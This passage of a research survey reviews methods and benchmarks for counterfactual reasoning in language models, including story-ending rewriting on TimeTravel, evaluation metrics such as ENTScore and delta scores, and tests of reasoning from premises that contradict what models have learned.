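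After the last round, DeLorean uses BERT to rank the candidate endings by how well each one follows the opening and how well its sentences follow each other. BERT suits this task because part of its original training was to judge whether one sentence follows another.

One weakness of the loss is that it compares the two endings position by position. If a rewrite adds a word near the start, every later word shifts by one place, and the loss counts these words as changes even if they are the same as before.

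DeLorean's endings had a BLEU score of 21.4, compared with 2.3 for GPT-2 endings that BERT had ranked in the same way and 64.9 for endings written by people. On a four-point scale, human raters gave DeLorean 1.66 for coherence with the new opening and 1.54 for minimal editing. The ranked GPT-2 endings scored higher for coherence (1.8) but lower for minimal editing (1.25). In direct comparisons, raters found the human ending more coherent in 61% of cases and DeLorean's in 10%.

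The same study found that the reconstruction model from the first TimeTravel experiments, which had trained by repeating old endings, copied the old ending word for word in 84% of cases. This helps explain its high BLEU score.

### Sketch and customize: blanking out words and filling the gaps

Hao, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Sketch and Customize*, split the task between two models. In the sketch stage, BERT takes the premise, both versions of the second sentence and the old ending, and labels each word of the ending as background, which stays, or causal, which depends on the changed sentence. Blanks replace the causal words, and neighbouring blanks merge into one. In the customize stage, GPT-2 takes the premise, the counterfactual sentence and the ending with its blanks, and writes a complete new ending.

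In one example, the setting of a scavenger hunt changes from a school to the woods. In the original, John and Bill go "from classroom to classroom" looking for clues, then find them all and win. A good sketch removes the classrooms but keeps the clues and the victory. The method's best version wrote that they "went to the woods and searched for clues". A GPT-2 model trained in the usual way on human rewrites copied the original ending, including the classrooms.

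BERT needs labelled words for training, but TimeTravel has none. Hao and colleagues therefore found the longest sequence of words that the old ending and the human rewrite share in the same order, and labelled those words as background and the rest as causal. The words labelled causal are the ones an annotator changed, which are not always the ones that depended on the old event.

Only about one word in five is causal by this definition, so BERT could get most labels right by calling everything background. To prevent this, the training loss gives more weight to causal words:

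loss = −[λ × sum of log P(causal) over causal words + (1 − λ) × sum of log P over background words]

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the share of the annotator's changed words that BERT found from 33% to 68%. But at 0.8, only 41% of the words BERT removed were ones the annotator had changed, so GPT-2 had to fill in many words that could have stayed. Hao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on sketches with extra blanks, random wrong words or shuffled words to prepare it for faulty sketches.

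Four annotators rated 100 endings from each version on a scale of 1 to 3. The last column shows the ROUGE-L overlap between the new and old endings.

| | Fits the counterfactual | Keeps the plot | Overlap with old ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on human rewrites | 1.99 | 2.17 | 89.9 |
| Random blanks | 1.91 | 2.13 | 80.6 |
| Blanks where the annotator made changes | 2.08 | 2.15 | 79.0 |
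| BERT's blanks, λ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.43 | 92.1 |
| BERT's blanks, λ = 0.8 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 64.4 |
| People | 2.22 | 2.25 | 79.1 |

The version with λ at 0.8 fit the counterfactual almost as well as the human rewrites, but it changed much more of the text. It also did slightly better than the version whose blanks marked exactly where people had edited. Hao and colleagues suggest that exact blanks leave GPT-2 too little freedom. In the scavenger hunt story, such blanks led the model to write that the boys went "from the woods to the woods".

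This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from identifying the causal words and how much from removing more words. The version with random blanks doesn't separate the two effects, because it removed only as many words as the annotator had changed. A fairer comparison would randomly remove as many words as BERT did with λ at 0.8.

### EDUCAT: editing one word at a time

Chen and colleagues developed EDUCAT, which starts from the old ending and makes small edits. Like DeLorean, it uses only existing language models and needs no training on rewrites. At each of 100 steps, it chooses a word to edit, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change.

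#### Where to edit

EDUCAT borrows the causal risk ratio from epidemiology, where researchers use it to compare the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment. Here the treatment is the counterfactual sentence s₂′, and the outcome is the ending:

CRR = P(ending | s₁, do(s₂′)) / P(ending | s₁, do(s₂))

The ratio is above 1 if the ending is more likely after the counterfactual sentence than after the original. Chen and colleagues again use the premise to represent all the common causes, so GPT-2 can estimate both probabilities without the do(·) operator.

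To find words that conflict with the new opening, they turn the ratio upside down and apply it to single words:

rᵢ = P(wordᵢ | s₁, s₂, earlier words) / P(wordᵢ | s₁, s₂′, earlier words)

A softmax then converts these ratios into probabilities of editing each word, by raising e to the power of each ratio and dividing by the total. In Chen and colleagues' story about Kelly, who originally beats a Mario game and in the counterfactual version never does, the numbers for four words might look like this:

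| Word | P after original | P after counterfactual | Ratio | Chance of being edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finally | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.68 |
| happy | 0.060 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.25 |
| last | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.03 |
| level | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.03 |

The method would usually edit "finally" or "happy" and leave "last level" alone, as a person would. But the ratio can miss a conflict when earlier words make the conflicting word predictable. After "They went from classroom to", "classroom" is almost certain to come next whether the hunt is at a school or in the woods, so its ratio will be close to 1 until an edit changes the first "classroom".

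#### What to change, and when to accept it

EDUCAT chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to replace the word, delete it or insert another. For replacements and insertions, RoBERTa suggests 100 words that fit the surrounding text, and the method draws one according to their probabilities. It then scores the edited ending:

π(ending) = P(ending | s₁, s₂′) × P(ending | s₁, s₂′) / P(ending | s₁, s₂)

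The first factor rewards fluency. The fraction that follows it is the causal risk ratio again, and rewards endings that suit the new opening better than the old one. The chance of accepting an edit is the smaller of 1 and

[π(new) / π(old)]^(1/T) × g(old | new) / g(new | old)

where g is the probability of proposing the edit or its reverse. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a complicated distribution. T starts at 1 and falls to about 0.36 over the 100 steps, which makes the method stricter. If an edit halves the score and is as easy to propose as its reverse, its chance of acceptance drops from 50% at the start to about 14% at the end.

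EDUCAT's score does not reward staying close to the old ending. The method makes few edits only because it starts from that ending and stops after 100 steps. With many more steps, it would move towards the highest-scoring endings and gradually lose any trace of the old one. The number of steps therefore largely determines how much of the old ending is kept, although causal invariance should determine this.

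#### ENTScore

Since BLEU rewards copying, Chen and colleagues also introduced ENTScore to measure whether an ending fits the counterfactual opening. It is a RoBERTa classifier trained on four examples from each of 28,363 stories:

| | Original ending | Rewritten ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original opening | Fits | Does not fit |
| Counterfactual opening | Does not fit | Fits |

The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "fits". It needs no reference ending, so a rewrite isn't penalized for wording that differs from an annotator's. On test stories, the larger version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.6 out of 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of coherence, compared with 0.33 for BERTScore and 0.26 for BLEU.

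To reward endings that both fit the opening and stay close to the old text, they combined ENTScore with BLEU in a harmonic mean:

HMean = 2 × BLEU × ENTScore / (BLEU + ENTScore)

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so neither copying nor starting afresh gets a good result.

| | BLEU | ENTScore | HMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the old ending | 1.4 | 54.2 | 2.7 |
| DeLorean | 23.9 | 51.4 | 32.6 |
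| EDUCAT | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| Reconstruction model | 76.4 | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-2 trained on human rewrites | 76.4 | 35.1 | 48.1 |
| People | 64.8 | 80.6 | 71.8 |

EDUCAT had the best HMean of the methods that need no training, but GPT-2 trained on human rewrites beat it on all three measures. EDUCAT's causal components helped only a little. Without the choice of conflicting words and the coherence fraction, its HMean was still 34.6.

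ENTScore is far higher for DeLorean than for EDUCAT, but human judges found EDUCAT's ending more coherent in 45% of comparisons and DeLorean's in 23%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier's score depends mainly on the changed sentence and too little on the premise, and that people are good at imagining a connection between events when a small edit leaves it unexplained. The training examples may also contribute to the mismatch. They never include an ending that fits neither opening, so the classifier was not trained to reject one. That would explain how GPT-2 could score 54.2 without being given the old ending.

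Chen and colleagues also tried using a smaller version of ENTScore inside EDUCAT to guide its edits. ENTScore rose from 32.3 to 42.0 and HMean from 37.3 to 42.8. This shows that a better measure of coherence could help, but part of the gain may come from grading the endings with nearly the same classifier that guided the edits.

### Treating background knowledge as a hidden variable

EDUCAT's ratio concerns interventions and involves no abduction. Mu and Li (2024), in *A Causal Approach for Counterfactual Reasoning in Narratives*, tried to include something like abduction. They criticise editing methods for exploiting the minimal edits in TimeTravel, which other datasets may not have. Their method adds a hidden variable z, representing the unstated background of a story, to BART, a network that reads one text and writes another.

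During training, one encoder infers z from the original story and the human rewrite, while another infers it from the original story alone. A penalty pushes the two results closer together so that the second encoder can be used alone at test time, when there is no human rewrite. The second encoder resembles abduction because it uses the original outcome to estimate something hidden. But z is a list of numbers, and Mu and Li do not show that it contains facts about a story, such as the narrator's allergies.

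They also used a model of everyday events to add likely consequences of the counterfactual sentence, and added a classifier that gives higher scores to endings that fit their openings.

| | BLEU | ENTScore | HMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with one example in the prompt | 36.4 | 82.6 | 50.6 |
| BART trained on human rewrites | 66.5 | 52.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) trained on human rewrites | 70.3 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
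| Mu and Li's full method | 67.0 | 56.2 | 61.1 |

The hidden variable alone raised BART's HMean from 58.3 to 59.4. The full method reached 61.1, but its extra classifier was trained on the same kind of examples as ENTScore, so some of that improvement may come from the similarity between the two rather than from better endings.

Without any training on TimeTravel, ChatGPT got a higher ENTScore than all the trained models, and slightly higher than Chen and colleagues had reported for people. Its HMean was lower only because its wording overlapped less with the references. The order of the systems can therefore reverse when the score measures fit with the opening instead of shared words. But given how the plain GPT-2 scored on ENTScore, this result does not prove that ChatGPT kept what it should have kept.

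Wang, Zhang and Du (2024), in *Beyond What If*, borrow more of Pearl's vocabulary. Their system splits each part of a text into two hidden variables, one for content that stays the same and one for content that varies. It replaces the varying part of the altered sentence and generates a new ending. They call these steps abduction, action and prediction, but they describe abduction as training the network to find the hidden variables, whereas Pearl's abduction concerns one particular case and starts with the equations already given. Their system can also change the background of a text, and they tested it on stories and financial news.

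### DTO: training directly on a score

Girard and Piccardi kept the architecture simple and changed how the model is trained. With their differentiable training objective (DTO), the model learns to improve a score given to its whole ending, whereas conventional training teaches it to predict the human rewrite word by word.

BLEU and ROUGE are unsuitable for this because they count matching words. A small change in the model's weights usually leaves the count as it was, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust them. Girard and Piccardi use BARTScore instead, which measures how well one text allows a BART model to predict another:

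BARTScore = (1/T) × sum of log P(reference wordₜ | model's ending, earlier reference words)

T is the number of words in the reference. If the model's ending has the same content as the human rewrite, the rewrite is easy to predict and the score is close to zero. Otherwise, the score is more negative.

Choosing actual words would also block the training signal, so DTO gives the scorer a weighted average of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. If the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.7 and "cold" 0.3, the scorer receives 0.7 times the vector for "wet" plus 0.3 times the vector for "cold". DTO also adds some random noise to encourage variety. Averaging the vectors lets the training signal travel back through the scorer, whose weights stay fixed, to the model learning to rewrite. That model is a BART with about 0.4 billion parameters, trained on TimeTravel's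 16,752 human rewrites.

#### The delta score

Girard and Piccardi also wanted to measure whether an ending had moved away from the original and towards the human rewrite. For any similarity measure M, they define

Δ = M(model's ending, human rewrite) − M(model's ending, original ending)

A positive delta means that the model's ending is closer to the human rewrite. Delta is usually negative, which Girard and Piccardi explain by the fact that the model is given the original ending but not the human rewrite.

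A simplified case makes the reason clearer. Suppose an ending has 30 words, the annotator replaces six of them, and M is the number of positions where two endings have the same word. The other 24 words are the same in both versions, so whatever the model does with them affects both similarities equally and cancels out. That leaves

Δ = (replaced words where the model matches the annotator) − (replaced words where the model keeps the original)

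An exact copy of the old ending scores −6, and a perfect match with the annotator's ending scores +6. If the model changes four of the six words and matches the annotator's word once, it scores 1 − 2 = −1, even if all four changes are sensible. Keeping an old word is much easier than matching someone else's choice of word.

Human rewrites would probably get a negative delta too. Hao and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 79.1 between human rewrites and the original endings, while *Back to the Future* reported 67.6 between one person's rewrite and those of others. The two calculations differ in detail, but they suggest a delta of roughly −11.

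In the simplified case, an ending that shares no words with either version gets a delta of 0, which is better than many reasonable rewrites get. Girard and Piccardi therefore also report the similarity to the human rewrite, and add it to delta for a combined score. They trained one version of DTO on the similarity, one on delta and one on the sum. Training on delta alone made endings less similar to the human rewrites than conventional training did.

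#### The main results

The first column below gives the published ROUGE-L scores. The other two follow from the combined scores by subtraction.

| | Similarity to human rewrite | Similarity to original ending | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, conventional training | 60.9 | 76.5 | −15.6 |
| DTO, trained on delta | 60.6 | 75.0 | −14.4 |
| DTO, trained on similarity | 61.5 | 76.9 | −15.4 |
| DTO, trained on the sum | 61.2 | 76.3 | −15.1 |
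| GPT-4o, no example | 46.9 | 54.9 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no example | 22.2 | 23.0 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, retrieved example | 50.7 | 57.5 | −6.8 |

Gemini had the best delta in the table when given no example, and its endings in that setting were the least like either version. With SacreBLEU, a standardised form of BLEU, some of the large models even had positive deltas.

For the last row, Gemini's prompt included a retrieved example, which was a similar training story and its rewrite. DTO scores much higher than both large models on similarity to the human rewrite, but most of that lead came with conventional training on human rewrites. BART reached 60.9 with that training alone, and the new objective added only 0.6 points.

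#### Does the small model reason better?

The small model learned from its training examples what TimeTravel's annotators usually do, such as how long their endings are and how much of the old wording they keep. GPT-4o and Gemini had to infer this from the instructions and at most one example. A single retrieved example raised Gemini's ROUGE-L from 22.2 to 50.7. The example probably showed Gemini what sort of answer to give, since one different story can hardly have taught it much about cause and effect.

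Much of the small model's score also depends on reusing text from the original ending. When Girard and Piccardi trained versions that did not receive that ending, their ROUGE-L scores were no higher than 26. Those versions still received the premise and the counterfactual sentence, which are enough to write an ending that makes sense.

Scoring against one reference at a time makes the problem worse. TimeTravel has several human endings for each test story, but Girard and Piccardi treated each as a separate test item. A valid ending that differs from one annotator's solution therefore scores lower on that item, even if another annotator wrote the same solution. For the story where Julie watches a soccer game from the stands, DTO and GPT-4o wrote similar endings in which she cheered as her team won, but GPT-4o added that she was ecstatic. DTO's ending scored 62.7 and GPT-4o's scored 58.2.

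Girard and Piccardi also held back the large models by limiting them to about 50 tokens, based on the length of the human endings. With a fixed example in its prompt, GPT-4o began an elaborate account of a game tied at three goals each, and the limit cut it off mid-sentence. That ending scored 16.7. A longer ending would have broken the minimal-edit rule anyway, so the low score is a fair measure of how well the model followed instructions, but it is weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

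Both large models are also at least two generations old, and Girard and Piccardi acknowledge that newer models or better prompts would improve the results. They report no human ratings of the endings, so they can't tell which model better understands what the counterfactual changes.

### What readers think of newer models

There seem to be no published human ratings of the largest models from 2025 or 2026 on TimeTravel. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' study of three small open models. Three annotators rated endings for 50 stories without knowing each ending's source, and all three ranked the human endings first. Their average scores for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 3, were 2.12, 2.12 and 1.68 for Qwen and 1.24, 1.60 and 1.24 for Llama. The three models' endings differed especially widely on these stories, so the averages may not be typical.

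On the full test set, Gemini 3 Flash rated people's endings 2.81 overall and the untrained models' endings between 1.94 and 2.22. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no consistent difference.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and learns to favour those with the highest reward. For each story, the model wrote 16 endings. A second language model rewarded each ending for the number of stages of a classic plot it contained: a stable situation, a disruption, someone noticing it, an attempt to deal with it, and a new stable situation. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama with ROUGE-L as the reward, which directly tests what happens when a model learns to maximise overlap.

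| Llama 3.1 | ROUGE-L | Logic | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| Trained on human rewrites | 83.5 | 2.32 | 2.26 |
| Rewarded for ROUGE-L | 86.3 | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Rewarded for plot structure | 29.9 | 2.79 | 2.55 |

The version trained to maximise ROUGE-L got the highest overlap but the lowest ratings, below even the untrained model. The best overall rating went to the version rewarded for plot structure, which had the lowest overlap. (These ROUGE-L scores use the closest of three references, so they are not comparable with DTO's.) DTO maximises BARTScore, which penalises paraphrase less than ROUGE-L does, but it also rewards similarity to a human rewrite, so DTO's endings could also score well on similarity and be rated poorly.

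A fourth annotator compared endings for 50 stories from two versions of Llama, one trained on plot structure and the other on human rewrites, without knowing which version had written which ending. The annotator preferred the plot-structure version 72% of the time. All four annotators co-wrote the paper, and one person's preferences are limited evidence, but this annotator's preferences agree with the judge's ratings.

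However, neither the rewards nor the ratings require minimal edits. An ending counts as complete if it has the same plot stages as the original, even if the events are different. The annotators' instructions allow a story in which someone catches flu and recovers to become one in which they have an accident, undergo surgery and die. After the plot-structure training, Qwen's and Olmo's endings had BLEU scores below 1 out of 100, so they kept almost none of the original phrasing. They may be better stories, but the ratings do not show whether the models kept the events that the counterfactual left unaffected.

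## Premises that contradict what a model has learned

The changed sentence in a TimeTravel story usually describes an everyday event, so it seldom contradicts what a model has learned about the world. Other tests use premises that conflict with common knowledge, such as that Paris is in Italy. A language model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training, includes the fact that Paris is in France. To reason from the false premise, the model has to set aside this fact but keep using others.

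In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025), Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The answer takes two steps:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The question doesn't mention this, so the model has to recall it.
2. Paris is in Italy. The model has to take this from the question and ignore what it learned in training.

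Yamin and colleagues call the first ability selective retrieval and the second contextual override. A model that uses only its stored knowledge will answer "France". A model can also err by relying too heavily on the prompt, but this question wouldn't reveal that error, because repeating the country in the premise gives the right answer. If the premise were that New York is in Canada, a model that repeated the country would wrongly place the Eiffel Tower in Canada.

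### Early tests

Frohberg and Binder's CRASS (2022) turns counterfactual conditionals into questions. According to Wang and colleagues, it compares a model's answers with answers that people have validated.

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains over 3,800 questions that require both reasoning from a false premise and looking up facts. Crowdworkers wrote them from Wikipedia passages. One asks which mountain would be the highest if Mount Everest dropped by 300 metres. The answer is K2, at 8,611 metres, because Everest would then be 8,548 metres high.

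Without access to Wikipedia, GPT-3 gave an accepted answer to 25% of the questions, or 27% when it reasoned step by step. Adding passages from a keyword search raised this to 46%. Many of the original errors therefore came from missing facts rather than difficulty accepting the premise.

Some of the questions also need very little counterfactual reasoning. One asks when the Tokyo Olympics would have started without Covid-19, and the passage gives the original date. Another is about a video game that came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. It asks for the year of the European release if the North American release had been at the same time as the European one. The expected answer is 1999, but the wording suggests changing only the North American date, which would leave the European date at 2001.

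#### The premise or a nearby word?

A model that reads "If cats were vegetarians" may predict that people would feed them cabbages. It could be following the premise, or the word "vegetarians" might simply make vegetables more likely. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, adapted sentences from psychology experiments to separate these explanations, and generated thousands more. They measured how often each model gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish":

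| Text before the final word | Right word | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If cats were vegetarians … Families would feed cats with | cabbages | 53.7% | 61.4% | 71.3% |
| Because cats are carnivores … Families would feed cats with | fish | 29.5% | 26.5% | 2.5% |
| If cats were vegetarians … In reality, families feed cats with | fish | 51.9% | 57.3% | 28.0% |

The words "in reality" should change the answer back to fish. They had little effect on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which were evidently responding mostly to "vegetarians". GPT-3 did change its answers on these generated sentences, but on the smaller set from the psychology experiments, its preference for the counterfactual word fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

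Li and colleagues then replaced the cats with unspecified "pets", so that stored knowledge could not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so a following sentence about what people actually feed them should end in "fish" rather than "cabbages". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of such cases, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians" and 73.8% without any first sentence. Mentioning vegetarians therefore made GPT-3 prefer "cabbages" more often, even when the sentence implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

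Surprisingly, the better the models had learned a fact, the more readily they followed a premise that contradicted it. Li and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more counterfactuals about well-known facts, which the models could have memorised.

#### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The method of adding and carrying still works in base 9, but sums memorised in base 10 do not. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes a task as a function f that maps an input x to an output, given a world w. The altered version keeps f and x but changes w.

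The models usually scored above chance on the altered tasks but well below their scores on the ordinary ones. A separate check tested whether the models understood the new rules. GPT-4 usually passed it but still did worse on the altered tasks, so misunderstanding the rules cannot explain most of its errors. Lack of practice might explain them, since a person who understands base 9 will also make more mistakes in it than in base 10.

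### Conflicting premises and the effects of fine-tuning

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with reasoning on) on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a further effect. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
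| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Unclear questions may partly explain the result for contradictory premises. The prompt asked the model to assume that rain makes deserts expand, but not that rain had stopped having its usual effects. Someone could accept the premise and still answer that excessive rain rots cacti.

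Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made it worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on invented facts until the networks could combine two stored facts to answer a question. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions with a false premise, which could change the first fact, change the second, or be irrelevant. The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, which gives the right answer when the premise changes the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower question. They never learned to handle irrelevant premises well, although a third of the training examples had them.

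In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out its intermediate steps without any false premises. It reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself had not erased the stored facts. When they included counterfactual examples from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three types. These networks could therefore learn when to override a fact, but fine-tuning taught them a shortcut instead.

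The small networks relied too much on the prompt, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the most trouble when the prompt contradicted what they had learned. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial models being trained for factual accuracy, but they did not test this.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

If all cats are dogs, then some cats are dogs. This argument is valid, even though its premise and conclusion are both false. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built CounterLogic, a benchmark of 1,800 problems like this one in nine logical forms. They tested 11 models on it and five other datasets, and told them to consider only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

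On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with world knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. This 14-point gap varies greatly between datasets. Individual models' scores imply an average gap of about 27 points on a set of syllogisms but only about 4 on CounterLogic itself. Only those two datasets came with believability labels. For the other four, Joishy and colleagues asked the models whether each conclusion was true and sorted the problems by the answers, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

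The gap was over 30 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B" and minimal for "if A then B; A; therefore B". Longer chains of reasoning did not widen it.

Joishy and colleagues also replaced the familiar words in syllogisms with random strings, such as "nsjf" for "cat". Accuracy was lower than with believable content but higher than with unbelievable content. The gap therefore arises both because believable content helps the models and because unbelievable content hurts them.

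#### Asking about the facts first

The same study proposed a remedy called Flag & Reason. The model is first asked whether the conclusion is factually correct. In a second message in the same conversation, it is given the argument and asked whether the conclusion follows. The method halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both questions in one message gave no improvement.

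The method did not help every model on every dataset. GPT-4o's accuracy on the syllogisms rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. Someone also has to pick out the questionable statement beforehand, which is easy with a syllogism but harder with an open-ended question.

#### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length often show much less of this bias. On valid syllogisms, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% whether or not the conclusion was believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared syllogisms where logic and belief agree with ones where they conflict:

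| Accuracy (%) | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The Qwen model also reasons at length, so reasoning does not guarantee that a model will avoid this problem. But short syllogisms are now too easy to reveal much of it in the best models in the table.

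A 2026 competition on syllogisms made resistance to this bias part of the score. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, it used the formula

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where the content effect measures how far believability sways the answers. A content effect of 0 leaves the accuracy unchanged, and a content effect of 1 reduces the score by 41%.

### Invented facts in longer documents

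Recent models still have difficulty with longer documents. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones but kept the structure. They asked nine models 1,200 questions about the originals and 12,000 about the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions.

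A completely fictitious document contradicts little of what a model has learned, so most of this loss probably comes from unfamiliarity. Conflict with learned facts seems to add to it. As the researchers replaced more of a document's details, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. A half-changed document might keep the real Apollo program but give it false dates.

Even so, when the models answered wrongly, they rarely gave the real-world answer, such as "France" in the Eiffel Tower question. Only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious documents matched the original fact.

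The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7% on the originals and 92.3% on the fictitious versions. This drop of only 3.4 points means 78% more errors. More reasoning did not narrow the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort, though the difference between the two effort levels was not statistically significant.

*CRiT-QA* (2026) replaces every fact in a chain of reasoning, along with the supporting evidence. This is a demanding test of override, but it doesn't test selective retrieval, because answering no longer requires any of the original facts.

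#### Larger models and plain language

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, found that a larger model can be worse at accepting a strange rule. They used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can rewrite the rules, so that lava becomes safe or the player controls a wall. For 45 situations, they took the model's probability for the move the rules support and subtracted its probability for the move common sense suggests, so a negative result means the model favoured common sense.

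The way a rule is written can determine whether a model follows it. Llama 3 70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in plain language, worse than the version with 8 billion parameters, but +0.29 when they were written as computer code. Xu and colleagues argue that code removes the usual associations of ordinary words. The code may also have been clearer, because it stated exactly what each rule changed.

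Models can also lose track of a premise partway through a long answer. Wang and colleagues looked for this in answers that scored below 60 out of 100 on WhatIfBench's open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its low-scoring answers, and the other five models did so in 30–39% of theirs.

### Policies with surprising effects

When Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness increased. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies like this one, all with published evidence of their effects. The paper classified the findings as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. For 26 policies, the models had to predict whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The other 14 had yes-or-no questions. Each model answered each question ten times with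 each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers in total.

The models got 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, but only 69.3% of the questions about direction. On the direction questions, they did about equally well on obvious findings (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69.0%). Compared with a plain question, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious findings but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overcomes their intuitions.

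Some of the errors may also come from how the questions are worded. A model might correctly remember that the fines increased lateness and answer "increase". But the question is about what would have happened *without* the fines, so the right answer is "decrease". Such slips would affect both obvious and counter-intuitive findings, which could explain why the models did no better on the obvious ones. Step-by-step reasoning may correct most of these slips, leaving mainly the errors caused by misleading intuitions.

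The best model, GPT-5.2, was right on 94.5% of counter-intuitive questions about direction, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 may have remembered the published findings, since He chose prominent studies that were probably in the training data. He argues against simple recall because a study's citation count did not predict accuracy. This is weak evidence, because all the studies were well known.

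### Do people reason any better?

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites decades of research on this bias in syllogisms, tests of conditional reasoning and judgments of probability. In He's study, three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 63–65% of the 40 policies right, lower than any of the models' overall scores.

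People make such errors too, so the errors don't prove that language models cannot reason. We don't conclude that someone has no grasp of logic when they reject a valid argument about cats being dogs. But an invalid inference is still invalid when people make it, and people and models may make similar errors for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also suggest that a model can learn from human writing without keeping much of this bias.

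### Deduction without causes

A model can reason from a false premise without reasoning about causes. The argument about cats and dogs depends only on the meanings of "all" and "some", and adding in base 9 depends only on the rules of arithmetic. Many of these tests therefore measure hypothetical deduction, one of several tasks that researchers call counterfactual reasoning.

Even the Eiffel Tower question is about location rather than causation. If Paris had always been Italian, France would hardly have held the 1889 World's Fair there, and the tower might not exist. "Italy" is the right answer only if we change the city's country and leave the rest of history alone. Changing only the country resembles Pearl's surgery on a single equation, but skips the prediction step, which would work out what else the change affects.

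The policy questions from He and the rain questions from Yamin and colleagues do concern causes. A model needs to accept their premises before it can work out the consequences, so failing to override what it has learned also hinders its causal reasoning. Success at overriding is weaker evidence about causal reasoning, because a model can place the Eiffel Tower in Italy without considering why it was built.

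## Counterfactual inference from stated causal rules

Another way to keep stored knowledge out of a test is to state all the causal rules in the question and give the events made-up names. The rules then determine the right answer, so a program can compute it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote 1,200 questions like this. In one of them, the rules amount to this:

| Event | What it takes to cause it |
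|---|---|
| Praf | Vank |
| Scud | Praf |
| Wrenk | Scud |
| Yobb | both Scud and Wrenk |
| Glim | Yobb |
| Spog | both Scud and Glim |
| Klep | Spog |

Vank happens with probability 0.6, and nothing outside the rules affects any of the events. We observe that Wrenk happened. Would Klep have happened without Praf?

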